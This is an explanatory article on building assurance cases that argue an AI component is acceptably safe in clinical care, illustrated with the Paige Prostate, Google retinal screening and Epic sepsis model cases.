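# Arguing that an AI component is safe for its intended use in clinical care: an assurance case pattern

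## What an assurance case is and how this pattern is built

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as security or fairness, in a stated setting. When the property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), engineers have relied on safety cases for about six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive industries. The National Health Service (NHS) in England now requires them for health IT. No clinical tool is free of risk, so the claim is that a system is acceptably safe, and the case has to define what counts as acceptable.

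*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a safety case from an NHS standard. Under that definition, the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and it must concern a given application in a given operating environment. The last condition is important for AI because a model that reads mammograms might be safe as one of two readers in a screening programme but unsafe as the only reader, even with the same code. A safety case therefore needs to address a specific use of the model rather than the model in general.

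Many safety standards prescribe a process for manufacturers to follow, with more activities for more critical systems. Despotou, Ryan and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services*, point out that this approach assumes that a more rigorous process yields a safer system. A manufacturer could complete every step without explaining how anyone dealt with a particular hazard (a potential source of harm to a patient), whereas a safety case has to contain that explanation. Despotou and colleagues built the skeleton of a safety case for the IT in an emergency department and reported that the work exposed gaps in the assurance and made it clearer who was responsible for which task. They judged this from their own experience, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. A benefit is still plausible, because people who have to write down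 why they think a system is safe tend to discover what they had been assuming. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, make the same case for transparency and regard a safety case as essential when software takes on part of a clinical decision.

### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually judge a clinical model by its results on cases that were not in its training data. The basic measures come from counting those results. In an invented example, a tool screens 1,000 people for a disease, and 20 of them have it.

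| | Has the disease | Does not have the disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the person | 18 true positives | 49 false positives | 67 |
| Tool does not flag the person | 2 false negatives | 931 true negatives | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a person with the disease whom the tool does not flag, and a false positive is a person without the disease whom it does. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 931 out of 980, or 95%.

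Developers report these two figures because overall accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. The tool in the table is right 949 times in 1,000, but a useless tool that never flagged anyone would be right 980 times.

Sensitivity and specificity alone do not determine how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. Only 18 of the 67 people the tool flags have it, or about one in four. If the tool had the same sensitivity and specificity in a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, about four in five flagged patients would have it, so clinicians in the two places would be right to treat a flag quite differently.

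Most models of this sort produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the tool raises a flag. A lower threshold means fewer missed patients but more false alarms. Developers often avoid this choice in their reports by giving the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Because the AUC covers every threshold at once, a hospital cannot work out from it how many patients the tool will miss at the threshold in use.

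Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, studied how manufacturers treat such figures in practice by holding three one-hour workshops with each of two companies. Manufacturer A had a deep-learning model that helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. Manufacturer B had one that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care, whom the company's staff then coach. Both judged the safety of their models mostly by performance metrics. If the metrics were acceptable, they considered the model's contribution to the wider system safe.

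Other things being equal, a model that makes fewer mistakes will hurt fewer people, and Manufacturer A said it found improved performance and improved safety hard to separate. But the company added that safety in a wider system depends on "more than just ML performance metrics", and it is easy to think of examples that support this.

The two false negatives in the table could both be patients from a minority group. If that group includes four of the 20 people with the disease, sensitivity is 50% in the group and 100% in everyone else, while overall sensitivity is still 90%. Laher and colleagues warn more generally that metrics not specific enough to the type of patient can compromise the safety of the wider system.

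A score can also give equal weight to errors that differ in harm. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by numbering tissue patterns from 1 to 5, and developers often report a model's agreement with them as a weighted kappa, a single figure that penalises larger disagreements more. Jia and colleagues observe that confusing pattern 3 with pattern 4 may do more harm than confusing pattern 4 with pattern 5. If so, a model could have a high kappa and still make the more harmful errors.

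Some facts also never reach the data. Habli and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 features of the electronic patient record. Some fluid losses do not appear in these records, and the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who any clinician at the bedside can see is already waterlogged. A test on past records would not reveal the problem, because those records lack the same information.

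A patient can also be harmed when the model's output is correct. If the hospital's software attaches a correct reading to the wrong patient's record, two people may receive the wrong care, and no measure of the model's accuracy will change.

Test results are still necessary, but somebody has to connect them to a claim about patients. An assurance case is where they do this, by explaining why the measure, threshold and test cases were chosen and what happens when the model is wrong.

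### The elements of the notation

Authors can write assurance cases in ordinary prose, but long prose arguments are hard to check, so many use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN is a diagram language in which a claim at the top branches into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. It has six main elements. The examples below come from an invented case for a mammogram reader like Manufacturer A's, not from the company.

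| Element | Role in the argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that the argument must support | The tool is acceptably safe as a second reader of screening mammograms. |
| Context | Information that fixes what a goal means and where it applies | Two readers examine every mammogram in this screening service. |
| Strategy | The reasoning that divides a goal into smaller goals | Take each hazard in turn: a missed cancer, a needless recall, a late result. |
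| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true without proving it | The human reader forms an opinion before opening the tool's result. |
| Justification | The reason why a goal or strategy is a suitable one | A division by hazard is suitable because radiologists and engineers searched the whole screening pathway for hazards. |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | The report of a trial on mammograms that the developers had kept out of training. |

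Context and assumptions look alike on the page, but context defines what a claim is about, while an assumption can turn out to be false. If it does, whatever depends on it loses its support. In the example, the argument depends on having two independent opinions. A reviewer might visit the clinic and find that busy radiologists open the tool's result before they look at the image. The trial report would still be sound, but it would no longer support the goal.

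In a diagram, goals are rectangles and solutions are circles. A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, which lets an author publish the structure of an argument without claiming to have all the evidence. Jia and colleagues put a diamond under each of the five lowest goals in their diagram.

### The pattern from top to bottom

A pattern is an argument structure with blanks that the writer of a new case fills in for a particular system. Laher and colleagues describe a safety argument pattern as making explicit how a claim, its context and the necessary evidence relate to one another. Patterns appeal to hospitals and regulators because they give cases for quite different products the same layout.

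The pattern for AI in clinical care has one top-level claim and two main branches. The first branch, development assurance, is the argument that the component's specification, training and testing were good enough for its intended use. The second, deployment assurance, is the argument that the component is safe as a particular care organisation installs, uses and monitors it. Curly brackets mark the blanks to be filled in.

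- **Goal 1.** {AI component} is acceptably safe for {intended use} in {clinical setting}.
  - *Context:* the purpose, patients, users and role in decisions that make up {intended use}.
  - *Context:* the boundary and version of {AI component}, and the wider system around it.
  - *Context:* the care pathway and equipment in {clinical setting}.
  - *Context:* the criteria by which {risk owner} judges a risk acceptable.
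  - *Strategy:* argue separately over how {manufacturer} developed the component and how {deploying organisation} deploys it.
  - *Justification:* hazards can arise from the component itself or from the way in which an organisation installs and uses it.
    - **Goal 2, development assurance.** {AI component} meets the safety requirements that follow from {intended use}.
      - Goal 2.1. The safety requirements address every known hazard to which the component can contribute.
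      - Goal 2.2. The data are adequate for training and testing against those requirements.
      - Goal 2.3. The trained model meets the requirements on cases that it has not met before.
      - *Solutions:* hazard analysis, data records, development log, test reports.
    - **Goal 3, deployment assurance.** {Deploying organisation} keeps the risks of using {AI component} in {clinical setting} acceptable.
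      - Goal 3.1. Local risk controls deal with the hazards that arise from installation and from the care pathway.
      - Goal 3.2. {Users} can use the output as the manufacturer intended and can recognise when not to rely on it.
      - Goal 3.3. The organisation can detect a decline in safety, and can correct or withdraw the component.
      - *Solutions:* results of local testing, training records, incident reports, monitoring data.

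The AI component here is the learned model together with its immediate software. It rarely harms anyone directly, but it contributes to harm through what other software and clinical staff do with its output. A claim that the component is safe therefore means little without a description of the system around it.

Goal 1 holds only if both branches hold. A well-developed model is still unsafe if the installation mixes up patients, and a careful hospital cannot use staff training to fix a model that misses half the cancers in one group. A gap in any lower goal therefore undermines the goals above it. If a hospital cannot detect that the model has become less accurate, Goal 3.3 fails, so Goal 3 fails, and the hospital has no grounds for asserting Goal 1, even if the manufacturer's test report is excellent.

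### Filling in the blanks

The two products in the study by Laher and colleagues are different enough to show how much depends on the blanks.

| Blank | Manufacturer A's product | Manufacturer B's product |
|---|---|---|
| {AI component} | Deep-learning model that reads mammograms | Deep-learning model that identifies patients at high risk of unplanned care |
| {intended use} | Second reader, to help radiologists decide whom to recall | Choice of patients for health coaching |
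| {clinical setting} | Breast screening sites where two readers examine every mammogram | A coaching service for patients of partner healthcare organisations |
| {manufacturer} | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
| {deploying organisation} | Each healthcare organisation that installs the product | Manufacturer B |

With the first column of entries filled in, Goal 1 becomes: "Manufacturer A's mammogram-reading model is acceptably safe as a second reader, helping radiologists decide whom to recall, at breast screening sites where two readers examine every mammogram."

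This matters because changing the intended use changes the claim that the evidence must support. Suppose that Manufacturer A replaced "second reader" with "only reader". The model and its sensitivity would be the same, but no radiologist would read the same image and so might catch the cancers the model misses. The old evidence would then support a different claim from the one being made. The company seems to have understood this, since it described clinical investigations of the model's performance both in double reading and on its own.

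What fills the blanks also determines which errors matter, so each company's target would make little sense for the other. At Manufacturer A, a false negative is a possible cancer that one of two readers missed. At Manufacturer B, it is a high-risk person whom no coach contacts, so the company aimed for no false negatives for extreme events such as death, as well as an AUC above 0.80.

The last row of the table affects how many arguments somebody has to write. Manufacturer B develops its model and runs the service, so one organisation can hold all the evidence for both branches. Manufacturer A sells to many sites. It can reuse most of its development argument, but each site has to make its own deployment argument, with its own equipment and staff. Manufacturer A runs its model again at every new site and recalibrates it if the results require it. Sites can differ more than one might expect.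 Jia and colleagues describe three NHS hospital trusts that connected the same product to their systems in three different ways.

### Where the pattern comes from

Most of this pattern's parts come from the University of York, which has a long association with GSN. In 2019, at the computer safety conference SAFECOMP, Chiara Picardi, Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and Ibrahim Habli presented a pattern for arguing the assurance of machine learning in medical diagnosis. Picardi and Habli explain the motive in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*. While developing an assurance case for a system that diagnoses retinal disease and refers patients, they looked into whether developers, who tended to concentrate on meeting or beating a performance measure, needed a reusable template that would make the clinical context clear.

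Researchers at York then generalised the approach beyond medicine. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component, with an argument pattern for each stage. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed engineering journal as *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

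The SAFR project (Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain) examined whether AMLAS, a general method, would suit hospitals. According to *Shakir Laher*, the University of York's profile of one of the project's researchers, the university worked on SAFR with NHS Digital (then the technology body of the health service in England), the British Standards Institution and the consultancy Human Factors Everywhere. The workshops with Manufacturers A and B were part of SAFR. Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suited healthcare if it came with extra guidance, which NHS Digital later published as *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*.

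They also found that AMLAS, though flexible enough to include a hospital's contribution, did not explicitly give the deploying organisation a part in the argument and had no stage for anything after deployment. Two companies are too few to support general statements about how manufacturers work, but this finding does not depend on sample size, because anyone can check it against the text of the method.

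In 2025, Jia and colleagues gave a worked example of the missing half, a safety case for a product that already had regulatory approval and was entering use in an NHS hospital. They argue that approval gives confidence in how a product was developed but cannot account for every way hospitals will install and use it.

The outline with both halves under one goal is a synthesis of this work, and no first publication of a combined diagram has been found. The development branch follows the 2019 pattern and AMLAS, and the deployment branch draws on the gap that SAFR identified and on the 2025 safety case. The University of York reports that a later phase of SAFR refined "deployment patterns" for organisations that adopt AI, so the project may well have combined the two branches first, but this is unconfirmed.

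## The top-level goal and its context: what is claimed, for whom and where

Goal 1 of the pattern is a single sentence. People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about it if they have different versions of the software in mind or different ideas of how much risk is tolerable. An author attaches context to the goal so that all reviewers judge the same claim.

It also matters who makes the claim. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, which discusses machinery such as fleets of mobile robots, Adler and Klaes (2022) give each organisation its own top-level claim. The supplier of a component claims that it has certain safety properties. The manufacturer of the whole system claims that it is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the company operating the system claims that it is acceptably safe as actually used. Goal 1 includes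 both an intended use and a clinical setting, so the manufacturer and the hospital each need evidence from the other to assert it.

### How safe is safe enough

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The standard gives no figure for how much risk is unacceptable, so each manufacturer must write down its own criteria. It must then estimate the risk from each hazard, compare it with the criteria and add controls where necessary. The preferred control is a safer design, followed by a protective measure such as an alarm, then a warning in the instructions. If the remaining risk still exceeds the criteria and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh that risk against the benefits of the intended use. It must also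 judge the residual risk of the device as a whole.

A team could mean at least three things by "acceptably safe": that every risk is below a fixed limit, that patients are no worse off than under current care, or that the benefits outweigh the residual risk.

Jia and colleagues used a fixed limit in their safety case for the Paige Prostate Suite, which helps pathologists find and grade cancer in biopsies. Their team of clinical, AI and safety specialists rated the probability and severity of each hazard, then looked up the overall risk in a matrix. Severity ran from negligible (a slight injury at most) to significant (death or permanent harm).

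| Probability | Negligible severity | Minor severity | Moderate severity | Significant severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Major risk | Major risk |
| Medium | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | Major risk |
| Low | Minor risk | Minor risk | Minor risk | Moderate risk |

Under the team's rules, a minor risk needs no further action and a major risk is unacceptable. A moderate risk needs either mitigation or a justification that the benefits outweigh it, so even this fixed limit depends partly on a judgement about benefits. The team rated a missed cancer on a slide as low in probability and significant in severity, which makes it a moderate risk. It judged that all the risks it had identified were acceptable.

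To apply such a limit, a team needs evidence of how often each hazard occurs and how much harm it causes. Jia and colleagues did not have enough operational data to calculate frequencies, so they relied on their experience of using the product. They defined a "low" likelihood as unlikely, rare or remote. Another team might reasonably rate the same missed cancer "medium", which would make the risk major.

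Jia and colleagues rated the probability that the tool would make an error, rather than the probability that a patient would come to harm, because clinicians stop many errors before they reach patients. The two can differ widely. In the previous section's invented example, the screening tool missed 2 of every 1,000 people. If a clinician who examines the same people catches 19 in 20 of the missed cases, one person in 10,000 leaves with undetected disease. If the clinician tends to overlook the same faint signs as the tool and catches only half, the figure is one in 1,000. Showing that harm stays below a given limit therefore requires evidence about clinicians as well as the model.

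A limit that covers only the model's errors avoids this difficulty, but the model may not be able to meet a strict one. According to Adler and Klaes, the most demanding level in general safety standards allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 uses. They put the usual error rate of learned models in common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000.

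A claim that patients are no worse off than under present care needs a comparison of care with and without the tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had such a comparison for Paige's detection module. Sixteen pathologists each examined 527 slide images with and without the software. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, which reproduces the agency's decision summary, reports that sensitivity rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points with the software (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

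These results are good evidence that pathologists read single slides no worse with the software than without it. But as the FDA pointed out, the study did not evaluate the effect on a patient's final diagnosis, which usually depends on several biopsies. Also, 14 of the 16 pathologists were generalists. Present care is different in a hospital where specialists read every prostate biopsy, and such a hospital might gain less from the software.

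A tool can also reduce one kind of error and increase another. Galen Second Read is another tool that helps pathologists find cancer in prostate biopsies. Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* reports that sensitivity was 93.9% with the tool and 90.5% under standard care, while specificity was 87.9% with the tool and 91.1% under standard care. In 1,000 cases, 200 of them cancer, using the tool would mean about seven more cancers found and 26 more false alarms. Whether this is "no worse" depends on which measure the team chose. A favourable comparison also means little if present care is poor, because a tool can match it and still miss many patients.

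Someone who accepts 26 false alarms for seven cancers is claiming that the benefits outweigh the residual risk. To support that claim, a team needs to know what happens to the patients afterwards, such as how many of the seven cancers needed treatment and how many of the 26 people had another biopsy and suffered complications. A study of slide images cannot provide this information. Nor did the study measure whether the software saves lives. An FDA director said in the agency's announcement of the authorisation that it ultimately could, which is a reasonable hope.

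Weighing benefits has other dangers. The people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed, and there is no formula for how many needless biopsies one earlier diagnosis is worth. A manufacturer can also use a large benefit to excuse a risk it could have removed cheaply, which is why ISO 14971 puts risk controls before the weighing of benefits.

For a diagnostic tool that joins an existing service, the comparison with present care is usually the most informative of the three, because investigators can measure care with and without the tool. It still needs a limit on the most severe hazards, since care can improve on average while getting worse for one group of patients. Where there is little present care to compare with, the argument depends more on weighing the benefits. In every case the risk owner should record the criteria before anyone sees the results, because it is tempting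 after a trial to pick the measure that went well.

### One product with different intended uses

An intended-use statement is the manufacturer's formal description of what a product is for. The US rule for software like Paige's requires the statement to specify the type of specimen, the inputs and outputs, the intended users, and the scanners and viewing software the product needs. It must also specify that the product is an adjunct (a supplement to the pathologist's own work) and that users should carry out their complete standard evaluation of the slide.

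The list is useful, but it does not fill every blank in Goal 1. It includes neither the care setting nor the software version. It also does not ask for a list of patients on whom nobody should use the product, although some manufacturers supply one. ArteraAI Prostate, for example, analyses biopsies after a pathologist has diagnosed cancer, and an FDA document on it rules out its use if none of the biopsy cores contains cancer. (A general-purpose chatbot, which people can ask anything, has no comparable list of uses.)

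The intended use of Paige's detection module differs between jurisdictions. The US FDA authorised it only as a second read, so the pathologist must review the whole slide and decide on a diagnosis before activating the software. Jia and colleagues report that the module's UK and European conformity marks also cover concurrent reading, in which the pathologist can consult the output during the first review.

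The outputs and equipment differ too. According to Sectra's *Paige Prostate Detect*, a marketplace page with text from the vendor, the European version adds a heatmap of suspicious areas and works with a second scanner. Yousfi and Retamero (2026), who work for the product's present owner, report in *The landmark journey of Paige Prostate* that the suite was certified under newer European rules in 2025, with four scanners.

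| | United States | UK and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| When the pathologist sees the output | After reaching a diagnosis | During the first review or after it |
| Output for a suspicious slide | One marked location | One marked location and a map of suspicious tissue |
| Scanners | Philips Ultra Fast | In the EU, at first Philips Ultra Fast and Leica AT2; since 2025 also Leica GT450 and Hamamatsu S360 |
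| Grading module | Research use only | Diagnostic use |

The order of reading affects which evidence is relevant. In the FDA's study, each pathologist made an unassisted assessment and an assisted one, which suits a claim about second reading. It is weaker evidence for concurrent reading, where the pathologist may never form an unassisted opinion. If the software marks nothing, a busy pathologist might search the slide less thoroughly, whereas in a second read the search is already over. A safety case for concurrent reading needs evidence on whether pathologists do this.

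The FDA considered the risk of false results tolerable partly because the software is used as an adjunct and the pathologist makes a professional evaluation. The software's role in the decision is therefore a risk control, and changing that role may weaken the control. *Clinical and technical evidence*, published by NICE, which advises the NHS on new technologies, describes a 2021 study by Perincheri and colleagues that tried Paige's software both as a second reader and as a filter to identify negative biopsy cores that no pathologist would need to review. Using it as a filter would be an extreme change, because nobody would look for the cancers it missed, just as when a mammogram model becomes the only reader.

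### Where the component ends

The goal needs to give the version number of the AI component. Paige released version 2.1.501 of its software before the studies that it submitted to the FDA, and the authorisation covers that version in a locked form, meaning it does not keep learning from the cases it analyses. The test results are for that version, and a goal that mentions only "Paige Prostate" would extend them to every later release.

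The author also has to decide which connected systems lie inside the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS to justify the safety of a learned component once it is part of a larger system, so the argument cannot simply leave out the connections. In the hospital that Jia and colleagues studied, software removes the patient's identity from each slide before Paige's system receives it. A separate tool translates messages between Paige's system and the laboratory's records, and the hospital then has to reattach each result to the right patient.

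If the boundary includes only the model, the argument doesn't cover a mix-up between two patients, and the goal could be true even though patients were harmed. But if it includes everything the hospital has connected, the manufacturer would have to vouch for software it has never seen.

Adler and Klaes suggest a way to avoid this problem. Each component has its own assurance case, with a guarantee that holds only if certain assumptions about the component's inputs are true. For each assumption, the author of the case then looks for another component whose guarantee matches it. In the hospital, the argument for Paige's software could assume that every slide is labelled with the right patient, and the argument for the laboratory's system would have to show that this is true.

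Some assumptions restrict how people may use the system because no other component guarantees them. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. The camera works only if it can detect that heat through clothing, so the operator may have to restrict what workers wear.

In diagnostic imaging, the corresponding assumptions are often about image quality. In Paige's test on 417 benign slides, its software raised 25 false alarms, which the Innolitics copy of the decision summary attributes to blur, pen marks and other artefacts. Specificity was 96.7% on slides from the main laboratory and 91.9% on slides from outside laboratories, which prepare them differently. A hospital relying on the first figure needs to know whether its slides resemble the main laboratory's.

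### Clinics that differed from the assumptions

Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, is a well-documented case of assumptions that did not hold. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, often in batches, and usually got results for normal-looking images within one to two weeks. Google's system could assess a photograph while the patient was still there. An earlier test used 25,326 images from the Thai screening programme, but only ones that were good enough to grade. In that test, deep learning missed fewer patients who needed referral than human graders did, with slightly more false alarms.

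Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the system with patients. They regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months, watched the nurses carry out screenings and interviewed them. A separate study measured the system's accuracy at the same time. The design is well suited to finding out why a tool fits badly into a clinic, but less so to estimating how often patients come to harm. The researchers also worked for the system's developer.

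The main difficulty was image quality. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set standard. Nurses in the Thai clinics were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images from the clinics that Beede and colleagues visited, according to Will Douglas Heaven's April 2020 report in *MIT Technology Review*. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some believed the rejected images showed no disease. Slow internet connections added to the problem, because the system had to upload each image for processing. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

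Google built in the rejections to protect accuracy, but whether they made patients safer depends on what "safe" means. If it means limiting wrong results, the rejections look prudent, because a model can't misdiagnose an image it rejects. They look worse when compared with existing care, in which a specialist would have looked at the photograph. Now the patient had to travel, and someone without a car or a day off work might not go, which a measure of accuracy on gradable images would miss.

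The researchers changed the procedure during the study. At first, every patient whose images were ungradable received an automatic referral. Eye specialists then began to review those images alongside the patients' medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without any change to the model.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* later reported results from a larger study in Thailand's national programme. Between December 2018 and March 2020, investigators screened 7,940 patients for inclusion and analysed the results of 7,651. The system identified sight-threatening retinopathy with an accuracy of 94.7%. Nearly a third of the patients received a referral, some still because their images were ungradable. Regional retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so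 the study supports a claim about the system only with that check in place.

Google later used its retinal system much more widely. Its undated article *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* gives a total of more than 200,000 patients, in places from European cities to rural India. That figure shows uptake but doesn't measure outcomes. The rejection rate from the 11 clinics came from an early version of the system, with the cameras and rooms of that time, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for current products.

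### From a vague goal to a precise one

A vague goal for a retinal screening tool might be "The AI is safe for diabetic eye screening." This claim is almost useless because it is compatible with both the successful test on gradable images and the trouble in the clinics.

A precise version for an invented product could be "Version 3.2 of the retinal model is acceptably safe for recommending which adults with diabetes a nurse should refer to an eye specialist, in the 12 screening clinics of one health district." The author would then attach the following context.

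| What the context fixes | Entry for the invented product |
|---|---|
| Patients and exclusions | Adults with diabetes who attend routine screening. People with sudden loss of sight go straight to a specialist. |
| Users | Nurses who have completed training in retinal photography and in the use of the tool. |
| Care setting | Primary care clinics with a darkened room for photography. The nearest specialist is at the district hospital. |
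| Input devices and image quality | Two named camera models. A specialist reviews every image that the model rejects, within one week. |
| Role in the decision | The model recommends referral or routine recall. A nurse may refer a patient against its recommendation, but may not cancel a referral. |
| Software version | Version 3.2, with a fixed threshold for referral. |
| System boundary | The model, its image-quality check and its upload software are inside. The cameras, internet connections and patient records are outside, with a written assumption about each. |
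| Criteria for acceptable risk | The clinics miss no larger a share of patients with sight-threatening disease than they did before. Patients without a result count as missed until a specialist has reviewed their images. |

A reviewer can check each entry. An inspector can visit a clinic to see whether the room is dark, or count the rejected images that have waited more than a week. The last entry also removes the manufacturer's incentive, under the vague goal, to improve the model's apparent accuracy by making it reject more images.

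A narrow claim is easier to support but covers fewer patients. A clinic with a third type of camera falls outside the context, as does one whose specialist has left, even if its staff notice no difference in the software. The district then has to restore the conditions, extend the argument with new evidence or stop using the tool there. The clinics with the fewest specialists, where screening would help most, may find the conditions hardest to meet.

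## Why the argument is divided between development and deployment

The manufacturer of the retinal model cannot tell when a clinic buys a third type of camera, and the clinic may not know that the camera matters. The strategy under Goal 1 therefore gives each organisation the part of the argument for which it can gather evidence. The manufacturer holds the training data and test results and can change the model. The hospital can see its own equipment, staff and patients, and can decide not to switch the tool on.

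Jia and colleagues instead divided the goal by hazard, with one branch each for missed cancers, false alarms, partly wrong outputs and late results. This makes it hard to overlook a hazard. But the branch on missed cancers combines the company's validation with the hospital's training and laboratory tests in a single subgoal, so a reviewer who found it weak would still have to work out who should repair it. Dividing the argument by organisation makes that responsibility clear, but neither organisation may address a hazard if each believes the other is dealing with it.

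### When the two halves add up

Each half of the argument is conditional, much like the guarantees that Adler and Klaes attach to components. The manufacturer claims that a given version of the component meets its safety requirements if certain assumptions hold, and the hospital claims to keep the remaining risks acceptable if the component meets those requirements. These claims support Goal 1 only if the hospital runs the version that the manufacturer tested, the manufacturer's assumptions hold in that hospital, and someone is responsible for every hazard.

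It is easy to check the version of a product like the Paige Prostate Suite. Hospitals can't adjust its locked algorithm, so someone only has to compare the installed version number with the one in the test report. Other companies often calibrate their algorithms for each site. Two hospitals could run the same version with different thresholds and miss different numbers of patients, so the record has to include the settings too.

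Ownership is harder to assign because a hazard may arise only when the model is connected to the hospital's ordinary work. In the study by Jia and colleagues, the hospital owned both the cause of such a hazard and its control. Its decision to remove patients' identities from the slides protected privacy but created a new way for a result to reach the wrong patient. Its IT specialists then built a control called contextual launch, which generates a unique link for each patient inside the laboratory's record system.

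One organisation often relies on a control that another has to carry out. A manufacturer may cite its instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision, but only the hospital can give pathologists enough time to do so properly. Unless the hospital accepts the task in writing, both safety cases could cite the control while nobody makes sure it works. A hazard log, the running record of hazards, causes and controls, should therefore name an owner for each control as well as for each hazard.

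Suppliers of other software complicate this further. Jia and colleagues report that a hospital may not get enough access to, or help from, the companies whose systems the AI must work with, and that this was one of the main difficulties of the deployment. Because the hospital has contracts with those companies and the AI manufacturer usually does not, the hospital will in practice be responsible for most of the hazards that arise between products.

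### One assumption, followed into the hospital

The choice of slide scanner shows what it means to pass an assumption from one argument to the other. A statement that the manufacturer takes as true becomes a goal that the hospital has to support:

- **Manufacturer's assumption.** The laboratory uses a scanner on the approved list, and its images resemble those in the validation study.
- **Hospital's goal.** Every image that reaches the tool meets that description.
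- **Hospital's solutions.** An equipment register, the results of a local test and a log of failed scans.

The hospital should start by checking the make and model of every scanner in the laboratory, including the backup, against the list. It should also check the file format and whether anything between the scanner and the tool compresses the image. These clerical checks would catch the simplest failures.

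A laboratory could use a scanner on the list but still produce different images and get worse results than the manufacturer did. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier study of another prostate model in which differences between scanners only partly affected performance, and the protocol for staining the tissue mattered more.

To find out, the hospital can run the tool on its own past slides with settled diagnoses. If the results are poor, it can scan the same slides on a second approved scanner. Better results on the second scanner would suggest that the first one is the problem. Equally poor results on both would suggest another cause, perhaps the staining or the mix of cases.

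However, a local test of ordinary size can't show much about rare errors. Suppose the tool flags all 60 cancerous slides in the test. A tool that misses one cancerous slide in 20 would still flag all 60 about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so the hospital can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need to test about 300 cancerous slides without a miss, and few hospitals will do this for every tool they buy. The local test mainly detects gross failures, so the hospital has to rely on the manufacturer's larger study for evidence about rarer errors. This is reasonable only if the hospital's slides resemble those in the study.

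If a product like Paige's performs poorly in the test, the hospital cannot retune it, but can change its own staining or scanner, ask the manufacturer to investigate, or decline to use the product.

### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

The best-known evidence that a developer's results may not transfer concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US company that supplies electronic patient records. The model repeatedly calculates a risk score for each hospital patient. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They analysed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted only the scores from before the onset of sepsis.

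The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The following counts come from the study's figures at a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached the threshold | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below it | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight would have been for a patient who developed sepsis. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it correctly identified, so the alert could have added little for most of the patients treated on time.

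The study covers only one health system, and the gap in AUC does not isolate the effect of moving to a new hospital, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently, which can change the score of an identical model. Epic also objected that the researchers had not done the tuning that should come before live use. If Epic was right, its published figures could not support a claim about a hospital that had not done that tuning, which is a good reason to require a separate deployment argument.

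In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a later study from Michigan, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that Epic's model did about as well as chance once they excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. The model may have looked better than it was because it was picking up signs of that suspicion, such as orders for tests. Ordering habits differ between hospitals, so a model that depends on them is unlikely to transfer well.

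The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed the definition of onset, made the model less dependent on orders for antibiotics and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the current version's performance. A hospital that trains the model also takes on part of the development argument and needs its own data and test results.

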